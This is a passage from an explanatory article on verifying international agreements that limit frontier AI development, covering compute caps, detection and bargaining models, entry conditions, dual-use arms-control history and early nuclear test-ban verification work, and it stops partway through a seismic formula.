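# Verification and entry conditions for international agreements on AI development

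## AI development agreements, verification and entry conditions

An international agreement on AI development is a commitment among states or companies to limit how they build the most capable AI systems, or to build them only under shared rules. Policy writers call these systems frontier AI, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones.

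Interest in these agreements comes mostly from two worries: capable AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and people could lose control of the systems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that dangers on this scale can bring even rivals to cooperate, but that a state that holds back alone may give an advantage to one that does not. A government considering an agreement will therefore want a way to detect cheating by the other side, which is the problem of verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that an agreement's political prospects can depend on solving it. The government may also set entry conditions, which are demands for the other side to meet before talks begin or before the treaty binds anyone.

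### What an agreement could limit

Developers create a model by training it, a process in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing done by computer chips, which is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

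The most discussed limit is a cap on the compute used in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or for ways of checking them, four of which specify compute thresholds. These four would prohibit training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of them would also set a lower threshold, at 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

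*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a draft treaty, estimates that sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip for data centres) need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same rate, 1,600 would reach 10²⁴ in a week, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁷ in sixteen weeks. A ceiling on training compute at the low end of this range would bind any firm with a moderate budget for renting chips, while one at the high end would affect only the largest developers. The draft treaty also caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP; without such a rule, developers could keep improving the models they had when the treaty took effect.

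An agreement could also limit data centres themselves. Two of the eight proposals cap the computing speed of a cluster of chips, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and both pair this with a training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. The speed limit would slow down a party that decided to cheat in a permitted data centre. A cluster running continuously at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would need about 116 days to reach the training ceiling, and one running at 10¹⁹ would need more than three years.

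Limits on research are harder to define. Baker and colleagues mention rules on experiments that use large amounts of compute to test new algorithms, because better algorithms let a developer get the same capability from fewer operations, which weakens any fixed limit on operations. The broadest proposal, advocated in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, is a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people.

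Other rules would govern release rather than training. A developer might have to test whether a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and delay wide deployment until further tests show that the risk is under control. The four guardrails in the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) are closer to this kind of rule. They call for humans to be able to step in when AI goes wrong and for independent experts to check how developers manage risk, and none sets a ceiling on compute.

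### Why compute is the usual handle

Governments worry about what AI models can do, but the draft treaty limits computation. According to its commentary, the drafters would rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would still tie the rules to capability. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. This approach depends on tests that rivals would trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours halting frontier development, and its *Summary* of work on verification methods judges that in 2026 capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

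That leaves the inputs to training, which are data, algorithms, electricity and chips. Data and algorithms take up little space and are easy to copy. Electricity is easy to meter but has many other uses. Large training runs need thousands of chips, usually housed in buildings that are hard to hide. Chip production is also highly concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres do no AI training and the chip supply chain is a bottleneck.

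Unlike ideas, chips can also be counted, so an inspector can calculate the most computation a site could perform in a given period. Suppose a site holds 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 100 days it cannot perform more than about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever its owner claims. If the agreement's ceiling is 10²⁷ operations, the inspector knows that this site alone cannot have exceeded it in that time.

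The bound is on operations, though, which are an imperfect proxy for capability. As chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, a given capability needs less hardware. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could maintain a fixed limit indefinitely, and that verification should instead focus on frontier development while others prepare defences against the capabilities to come. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so counting chips does not reveal their purpose. A model that needed a huge cluster for training may also do harm when run on a small one. Monitoring compute therefore works well for large training runs but poorly for many uses of existing models. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons.

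### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Writers on arms control distinguish between monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people run together in ordinary speech. Monitoring means gathering evidence. Verification includes monitoring, but also means judging whether a party is keeping its commitments. Enforcement means acting against a party that has broken them. For example, recording a data centre's power use every hour is monitoring. An analyst who compares the readings with the owner's account of the work and concludes that the account cannot be true is doing verification. If other states then cut off the owner's supply of chips, that is enforcement.

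Nuclear non-proliferation assigns verification and enforcement to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states comply and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. The two functions may be less separate for AI, because engineers could in principle build chips that block prohibited runs, which would both verify and enforce compliance. Baker and colleagues warn that this could be abused and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

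Research on AI verification borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that must show compliance, and the verifier is the party or body that must be convinced. A treaty can make a prover's refusal to cooperate a breach in itself. But even an honest company may have to expose its model, code or data to prove that a training run was permitted, and rivals would like to steal all three. This is the transparency-security trade-off, and it is why so much work on AI verification concerns ways to test a claim without seeing everything behind it.

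### Declared and undeclared activity

A verification system usually starts with each party declaring what it holds and what it does. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, owners and users of large clusters would declare the clusters and the work done on them. The verifier then checks that what they declared is true and permitted. It also has the quite different task of finding what they left out.

Verifiers have to check declared activity and detect undeclared activity. A declaration can be false, as when a company reports a small training run but carries out a large one. It can also accurately describe a breach, such as the release of a model that never had its required tests. Undeclared work might take place on a cluster the verifier knows about, or a party might build a secret cluster, which auditing the records of known data centres would not detect.

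A party that wants to cheat can choose the method least likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier would catch a false training record nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten. A cheat who knows this builds the hidden data centre, so the whole system catches cheating about three times in ten, however good its audits are. Baker and colleagues accept that this is a simplification. Hiding a data centre may cost so much that the cheat prefers a method more likely to be caught, and a party could also combine several breaches, each too small to notice. To guard against such combinations, they propose setting the level that triggers each check below the real limit, for example at half of it.

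The analysis covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Under the draft treaty's method of counting, 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the level at which the treaty would prohibit training and a thousand times the level at which monitoring would begin. Evidence that states could verify activity on this scale does not show that they could verify training near the treaty's thresholds.

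### Four kinds of entry condition

An entry condition is something a party must do or accept before it may join talks, stay in them, or join the finished agreement. Most confusion about these conditions comes from failing to distinguish demands that apply at different stages.

The earliest entry conditions are demands that a government must meet before talks begin. For example, one government might refuse to negotiate until the other hands over a list of its large data centres. The second government would then have to disclose this information before knowing what it would get in return.

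A standstill applies during negotiations. Both governments might halt all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP while their delegates meet. The halt needs some verification even though the treaty's inspectors do not yet exist, and it favours whoever was ahead when it began.

An agreement's final text sets the requirements for joining it. In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reported that any country may join if it commits to comply with the provisions. That requirement is close to the minimum, whereas an agreement on compute could require a country to declare its chips and admit inspectors before joining.

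Finally, the entry-into-force trigger determines when the agreement starts to bind the states that have accepted it. The same convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A state can meet a joining requirement by its own efforts, but it cannot bring the agreement into force alone. This can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. The threshold is hard to set for AI because five ratifications by states with hardly any chips would limit nothing, while requiring every major chip-owning state to ratify would give each of them a veto.

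The terms for leaving an agreement affect how much a party risks by entering it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that START ran for fifteen years and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Who the parties might be

The smallest agreement that would matter is one between the United States and China. Their dialogue on AI in 2026 led to an understanding about human control of military decisions, but it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Two parties have fewer interests to reconcile than a hundred, but these two cannot cover everything, because a third state that hosts large clusters could misuse them or rent them to a party that wanted to cheat.

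Bringing in many states closes some of those gaps but makes vetoes possible. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pressed for quick adoption of binding rules. The forum needs every member's consent, and arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected, so the meeting settled for two more years of drafting, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A coalition of the willing can avoid such vetoes but may lack key states. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier AI and enable verification, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists neither the United States nor China among them.

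Companies own many of the chips and employ the people who know how to use them. They could make an agreement among themselves, as OpenAI's proposal for shared standards suggests. The company complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable rules. A treaty between states would more likely regulate the companies than include them as parties, and each government would be answerable for the companies on its territory. States do not always accept that responsibility. The Council of Europe's convention lets each state decide how far private firms must comply, and it exempts activities that protect national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

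As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on frontier AI development. The British government hopes that the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, but *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

### The kinds of evidence

There is no international agreement on AI development to study, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Formal models can show what follows from stated assumptions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through an example in which a pause on frontier AI is sustainable for 18.9 months, a figure that depends on the assumed costs and growth rates. Arms control and peace processes show how governments and armed groups have behaved, but the weapons involved differ from software in important ways. Engineers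 can establish whether a device detects a forbidden training run, but finding out whether a rival would let anyone install it requires studying the record of inspectors and asking negotiators.

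## What models of bargaining and inspection predict

Most formal work on arms agreements starts from the puzzle of why wars happen. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so both should be better off with a settlement that divides the stakes roughly as the war would have. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and argued that essentially two mechanisms stop rational leaders from reaching them. The first is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to misrepresent both. The second is the commitment problem. A bargain may suit both sides today even though one will later gain by breaking it, and a promise made now can't remove that incentive.

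### The commitment problem

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year, and a war would settle ownership for good. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 a year by fighting. War is then worth 50 a year to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker, so both prefer any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Now suppose both expect the stronger state's chance of winning to rise to 90% next year. From then on, it could get 80 a year by fighting and would accept no less, which would leave the weaker state at most 20. If the dispute goes on long enough, the weaker state does better to fight now for 30 a year than to wait for 20, however generous the first year's terms are. The stronger state could promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but the weaker state has no reason to believe it.

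Inspectors do not solve this, because they can certify the stronger state's forces every day without changing what it will want next year. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way. Two governments might both honor a two-year halt on large training runs while algorithms keep improving. The reward for breaking the halt would grow, perhaps more for one party than for the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, as sources of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

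Some treaty terms help more with commitment than with detection. For example, a cap on the computing speed of clusters gives others more time to respond after a party starts a forbidden run, which reduces what that party gains by breaking the agreement.

### How likely detection has to be

Call the gain from undetected cheating *G*, the loss if caught *L*, and the chance of detection *p*. Cheating brings *G* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth

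(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

If complying counts as zero, cheating fails to pay when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which rearranges to

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, *p* must exceed one third, so a verifier that catches only two violations in five can still deter them all. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) relies on this reasoning in proposing a pact between the two countries. It argues that perfect verification is impossible, and proposes instead to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that complying becomes the rational choice.

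Deterrence depends heavily on whether other states act on what the verifier finds. If a state considering cheating expects others to impose the penalty only half the time, *L* falls from 20 to 10 and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to one half.

The formula also assumes that a party loses its gain when caught. That is reasonable for a half-built warship but less so for a model, which its owner can copy in secret once training ends. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that detection at that stage comes too late to be a warning. If a party that cheats keeps *G* even when caught, cheating is worth *G* − *pL*, and deterrence requires *p* to exceed *G*/*L*. With the same numbers, the threshold rises from one third to one half. If *G* is as large as *L*, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

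Long projects are easier to deter because a verifier gets more chances to detect them. A monthly check with a 10% chance of exposing a secret run has a 34% chance of exposing one that lasts four months, just above the one-third threshold, but only a 19% chance if the run lasts two. These figures treat each month's check as independent, but a run hidden well enough to escape the first check may well escape the rest.

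### Why most accusations can be wrong

A verifier could catch every cheat by accusing every site, so the chance of detection means little without the rate of false alarms. Let 1% of sites cheat, and let a test flag 90% of the cheats and 2% of the honest sites. Among 10,000 sites, 100 cheat and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Of the 288 flagged sites, 90 are guilty, or about 31%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of guilt after a flag:

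(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.31.

The test is fairly accurate, but honest sites outnumber cheats 99 to 1, so it flags more honest sites than cheats. If only one site in a thousand cheated, about 4% of flagged sites would be guilty.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it is equally accurate, it will flag 81 of the guilty sites and about four of the innocent ones among the 288 already flagged, so a site with two flags is guilty about 95% of the time. However, 19 of the original 100 cheats now escape. Errors are also often not independent. An honest data centre with an unusual pattern of power use, for example, might fail both tests for the same reason. These errors are a reason to treat a flag as grounds for a closer look rather than as proof of a breach.

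False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they punish parties that comply. If every flag brings the penalty and honest parties face a false-alarm rate of *f*, complying costs *fL* on average, and the condition becomes

*p* > (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*).

A 2% false-alarm rate raises the threshold in the example only from 33% to 35%, but a 30% rate raises it to 53%. The threshold rises because a government has less reason to comply if it expects to be blamed whatever it does.

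### How much access satisfies both sides

States could let inspectors in to guard against secret cheating, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. Each round, the watching state either offers to settle their disputes or takes a costly action, such as building up its own forces or going to war. The state that can arm decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in arms. An appendix shows that the main results hold when both states can arm, as two AI powers could.

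Without a deal, the first state arms, because a stronger state can demand a better settlement. Its rival may respond with an arms build-up or an attack. Both would save money by agreeing that the first state will refrain from arming and get better terms in return. When the watching state relies only on its own spies and satellites, such a deal is possible if (leaving out a discount for future payoffs)

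[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λW* − *k*.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and success is worth *W* more than getting caught. The left side is the threat that deters cheating. The watching state can offer a reward of at most *S*, the value that the deal saves, and later withdraw it. It withdraws the reward if the arming succeeds and so becomes known, or if the arming fails and it detects the attempt. It detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*. If *λ* is 10%, *k* is 1, *W* is 50 and *S* is 10, the temptation is 4 and *τ* must be at least one third to deter cheating. If *W* is 80 instead, *τ* must be at least two thirds.

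Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state reveals its success at once because it wants others to make concessions. This assumption fits weapons better than software, since the owner of a secretly trained model might prefer to use it quietly. Their model also leaves out false alarms, which they expect to matter little at modest rates but to make a deal harder to sustain as the rate rises.

When spies and satellites are not enough, the host can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where the host is weak, and if they learn enough, the watching state will do better to attack or out-arm the host than to keep the deal. Inspectors therefore need enough access to deter the host from cheating, but not so much that the watching state would exploit what it learned. For example, if deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection, and the watching state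 would turn on the host only once access gave a 75% chance, any level of access between the two would work. If the watching state would turn on the host at 45%, no level of access would satisfy both sides, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

This is the transparency-security trade-off, and in the model it is decisive. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a breach as it happened and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave it no worse off militarily. The trade-off is a commitment problem, because the watching state cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors see.

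Coe and Vaynman test the model on three groups of cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. American officials mostly read the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks were. In the 1980s, the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 followed once negotiators had narrowed the access and found a sensor that could identify a banned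 missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The documents from these cases are good evidence that officials worried about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it prevented agreements. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that isn't a measure of how much arming the trade-off caused. In the Iraqi case, other things being equal, a regime that expected its enemies to seek its overthrow under any deal would have had little reason to sign one.

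### Dual-use technology and the place of AI

The prospects for inspection depend heavily on the technology being inspected. Almost every technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both military and civilian applications, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two properties that the term "dual-use" combines. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes inspection riskier for the host, because inspectors will also see things unrelated to the agreement.

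They coded 24 weapon technologies on both properties and recorded whether states had agreed to limit them. Five technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. The following counts show how many episodes ended in some agreement.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16, including 3 where victors imposed limits on defeated states |
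| **Hard to distinguish** | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5, with no verification |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a dead zone. It contains cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement in that cell is the Biological Weapons Convention. By Vaynman and Volpe's own coding, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral.

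The table supports the theory's claim about distinguishability better than its claim about integration. All 18 episodes with distinguishable technology produced an agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 with indistinguishable technology. Integration made no difference in the top row, and the gap between three in six and one in five could easily be chance. Vaynman and Volpe's better evidence on integration comes from the form that agreements took. In eight of the episodes with widely used, distinguishable technology, states relied on their own intelligence gathering and admitted no inspectors.

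One coding decision also matters for AI. Chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology both score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone but chemical technology among the narrow uses, because armed forces kept chemical weapons in specialised units. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, which chemical companies accepted after pressing for limits to protect their trade secrets. If chemical technology were moved to the dead zone, two of the six cases there would have agreements, including a verified ban on a technology found throughout the economy.

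Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. They are extrapolating, since their data exclude technologies that can only be components of weapons, such as microprocessors, or that only enhance weapons. They also treat AI as a single technology. AI in general is as integrated as any technology could be, but a cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial site that draws a lot of power, and Daley places it somewhere between a missile silo and a biology laboratory. Harack and colleagues agree that the transparency-security trade-off is the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but they expect that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort, even assuming that algorithms improve rapidly and militaries use AI for secret work.

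If a limit on computation applies to civilian and military training alike, the verifier does not have to tell them apart, which is another advantage that the two-by-two scheme does not capture. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell tanks from tractors by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, at great cost to their economies. A compute threshold is a milder version of that ban, and it would deprive civilians of whatever benefits the forbidden models would have brought. The verifier still has to tell a large training run from a permitted use of the same chips, and the host still has to worry about what else is running on them.

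### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley thinks these difficulties make each other worse. His test case is a pact between the United States and China under which each would declare every training run above some threshold and let the other monitor it. Fear of espionage leads each government to restrict the data it hands over. Less data leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the pact use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of espionage. Better AI speeds up this cycle and can make an agreement harder to reach even as it improves monitoring, because software that can spot a forbidden run in a data centre's records can also infer from them how a laboratory works or how fast a country could mobilise its chips. A host must also worry about what future software will find in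 data it hands over today.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both limits: the watching state needs less access to be confident, and the host can safely allow less. Suppose the watching state used to need six units of data and the host could tolerate sharing seven. If better software reduces these to four and five, a deal is still possible. If it reduces them to four and three, the better software has made a deal impossible. Daley is right that this can happen, but whether it will depends on how far each limit falls, and he measures neither. Privacy-preserving tools are relevant because they are meant to reduce the access the watching state needs without reducing the access the host can safely allow.

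The loop can level off. If the two sides start 10 units apart on access, and each unit of disagreement provokes a further demand of half a unit, the gap grows by 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and settles at 20. If each unit provoked 1.2 more, the gap would grow without limit. Both cases are consistent with Daley's account of how the steps connect, but agreement is hopeless only in the second.

His historical evidence shows the links more clearly than the acceleration. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley treats both figures as political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe describe American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons that failed three times between 1978 and 1989, and they find both a need for inspections and a fear of them throughout. The INF negotiations, by contrast,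 produced a treaty. American demands for access shrank once officials considered what Soviet inspectors would see in return, and the United States accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. Designers would specify and test what each monitoring channel reveals beyond compliance, and a panel that both sides trust would examine possible evasions before opponents could exaggerate them. He also concedes that his whole argument assumes both governments want warning of each other's progress. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have no reason to give its rival any warning, and better monitors would not change that.

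### What a precondition does

Governments often set preconditions for negotiating, and bargaining theory offers a reason to do so. A precondition can separate governments that want an agreement from those that want only the talks. Suppose a government must give up something it values at 20 to meet its rival's precondition. A sincere government expects to gain 30 from the agreement, so it meets the precondition. A government that hopes only to delay its rival expects to gain 10, so it refuses. The rival can therefore infer from the response whether the government is sincere. It could not infer this from a statement of good intentions, because an insincere government can make the same statement without giving anything up.

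Sincerity can be hard to define. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons why states negotiate: to disarm, to make war less likely by stabilising the balance, and to gain an advantage. He finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government that hopes to gain an advantage may still sign and keep an agreement, so requiring sincerity too strictly could exclude a useful partner.

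The screen also works only if the burden of meeting the demand is greater than the value of the talks to an insincere party and less than the value of the agreement to a sincere one. In the example, both governments would enter if the burden were 5, and neither would if it were 35. The burden can also differ between parties for reasons unrelated to their intentions. A demand that each side list all its large data centres is a light burden for a government that has already published most of them and a heavy one for a government whose military uses the same buildings. Refusal is then as much a sign of vulnerability as of bad faith, and Iraq's treatment of its inspectors shows how easily a rival can mistake one for the other.

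A government that meets a precondition makes a concession before it gets anything in return. Suppose the concession leaves it 20 units worse off, and it cannot undo that loss by walking away. Any agreement worth more than zero is then better than none, so its rival can offer one worth only 5. The government ends up 15 units worse off than if it had refused the precondition. A sincere government that foresees this will refuse, so the demand may exclude the party it was meant to identify. This is Fearon's commitment problem: the side that sets the condition cannot bind itself to be generous later. The problem is smaller if both sides are asked for equal concessions, or for steps that each can reverse if talks fail.

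Conceding without conditions also risks giving up leverage. In 2021 the United States extended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with Russia, for five years. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons outside the treaty. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate minority leader, complained that President Biden had granted the extension without getting anything in return. The critics wanted to trade the extension for future talks, but a government that valued the treaty's existing limits could reasonably want to keep them even without those talks.

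Some political scientists put less weight on the terms of entry than on whether the parties are ready to talk. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that discussion of arms control focuses on how to prove compliance without helping spies, and turns to the prior question of why adversaries negotiate at all. I. William Zartman argues that a conflict becomes ripe for negotiation when both sides believe they are in a stalemate that hurts them and can see a possible way out. He considers ripeness necessary for talks to start but not enough for them to succeed. A precondition cannot create such a stalemate, and a harsh one may keep the parties from seeing a way out.

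Applied to AI, the theory suggests that talks will stall as long as one side believes it can win the race with losses it can bear. The theory is hard to test because it depends on what leaders perceive, which outsiders often learn only after talks have begun. By then, they may be tempted to infer from the talks themselves that the moment was ripe.

*Getting to the Table* (1989), edited by Janice Gross Stein, is a standard reference on prenegotiation, the period in which governments decide whether to negotiate, with whom and about what. Contacts at this stage let them explore an agreement without committing to one. Both sides are more likely to be able to meet a condition that emerges from these contacts than a demand announced in public at the start. For AI, officials might first agree on which data centres a declaration would cover, and only then make the declaration a condition of formal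 talks.

### The numbers that nobody has

These models show which quantities matter, but not how large they are. The least well known is the gain from cheating, *G*. If a secret training run would put a country a few months ahead, *G* might be of the same order as the penalty, *L*, and a moderately good verifier would be enough. If it would bring lasting dominance, *G* could be a hundred times as large as *L*. With *L* fixed at 20, the chance of detection has to exceed one third when *G* is 10, 80% when *G* is 80, and 99% when *G* is 1,980. Disagreements about how good verification must be are often disagreements about the value of winning, which better sensors will not resolve.

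*L* depends on what other governments would do after a breach. They would have to decide at the time, when punishing a major chip-owning state might hurt them too. Whether a government is deterred from cheating depends on its own estimates of *G*, *L* and *p*, and two governments can each act rationally on different estimates.

Estimates of *p* rest on a record that omits undetected violations. American analysts missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War because Iraq hid it. By 2002 they had wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that the analysts relied almost entirely on presumption, since Iraq's earlier success at concealment had taught them not to expect direct evidence. An exercise in which one team hides a training run and another searches for it can measure *p* only for the concealment methods that the first team thinks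 of, and a government with years to prepare may think of others.

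## Verification work that came before arms-control treaties

Scientists have sometimes worked on verification for years before governments agreed on a treaty. The best-documented case is the nuclear test ban. Between 1958 and 1963, American, British and Soviet experts estimated how many tests a monitoring network would identify and how many earthquakes it would mistake for tests. Estimates of this kind are still missing for AI. Many of the test-ban estimates were badly wrong, and the errors made a full ban harder to reach.

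### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union wanted to stop nuclear testing first and set up controls later, because it thought inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. The United States wanted controls first, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. In 1958 they agreed to a meeting of experts without settling which should come first. President Eisenhower had called technical studies "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test-ban treaty), Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether one was feasible.

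The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. A single Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The Americans brought about a dozen scientific advisers and three junior diplomats. The Soviet delegation included a very senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

The experts had little trouble with tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were harder, because a buried explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. They had data from only one contained underground test, an American explosion in 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT). To tell explosions from earthquakes, they relied on the direction of the first ground movement at each station. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every distant station should record an upward movement first, whereas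 an earthquake should make at least some stations record a downward one.

The size of the network depended on how small a test it had to identify. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 posts and wanted to use existing earthquake stations as well. Western delegates objected that a host country could disguise an explosion's signal at most of those stations by switching a few wires. The Americans calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested aiming for five kilotons instead, and the conference adopted a version of his plan with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The experts expected this network to identify 90% of disturbances equivalent to five kilotons or more, which would leave 20 to 100 a year that might be tests. Inspectors would visit those sites to look for recent tunnels and, if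 suspicion was high, drill for radioactive debris.

The CIA's Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, thought the Soviet delegation had made major concessions to get an agreed report. It had accepted the principle of inspection, foreign observers on flights over Soviet territory, and 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, each with at least 30 people. It had also pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a halt in testing rather than risk being caught in a secret test, and it did so three years later.

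The report did not settle who would order an inspection. Western governments wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to one. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### How new data undid the consensus

Formal test-ban negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart, Tsarapkin, that new underground tests in Nevada indicated the proposed monitoring network would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress to expect 700 to 3,000 ambiguous earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, instead of 20 to 100. Only two of the eight explosions in the new series had produced seismic data good enough to judge the system by.

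Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that a country trying to evade detection could make a bomb's seismic signal up to 300 times weaker by setting the bomb off in a large enough underground cavity. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to get around it. Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory, recalled that the delegates seemed stunned that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

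The pessimistic estimates turned out to be wrong. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales report, seismologists could see that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that looked like five-kiloton explosions was roughly zero a year. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated how small a tremor a network could detect. He had also misjudged how yield relates to magnitude, the logarithmic scale for the size of a tremor. He apparently used

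*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*,

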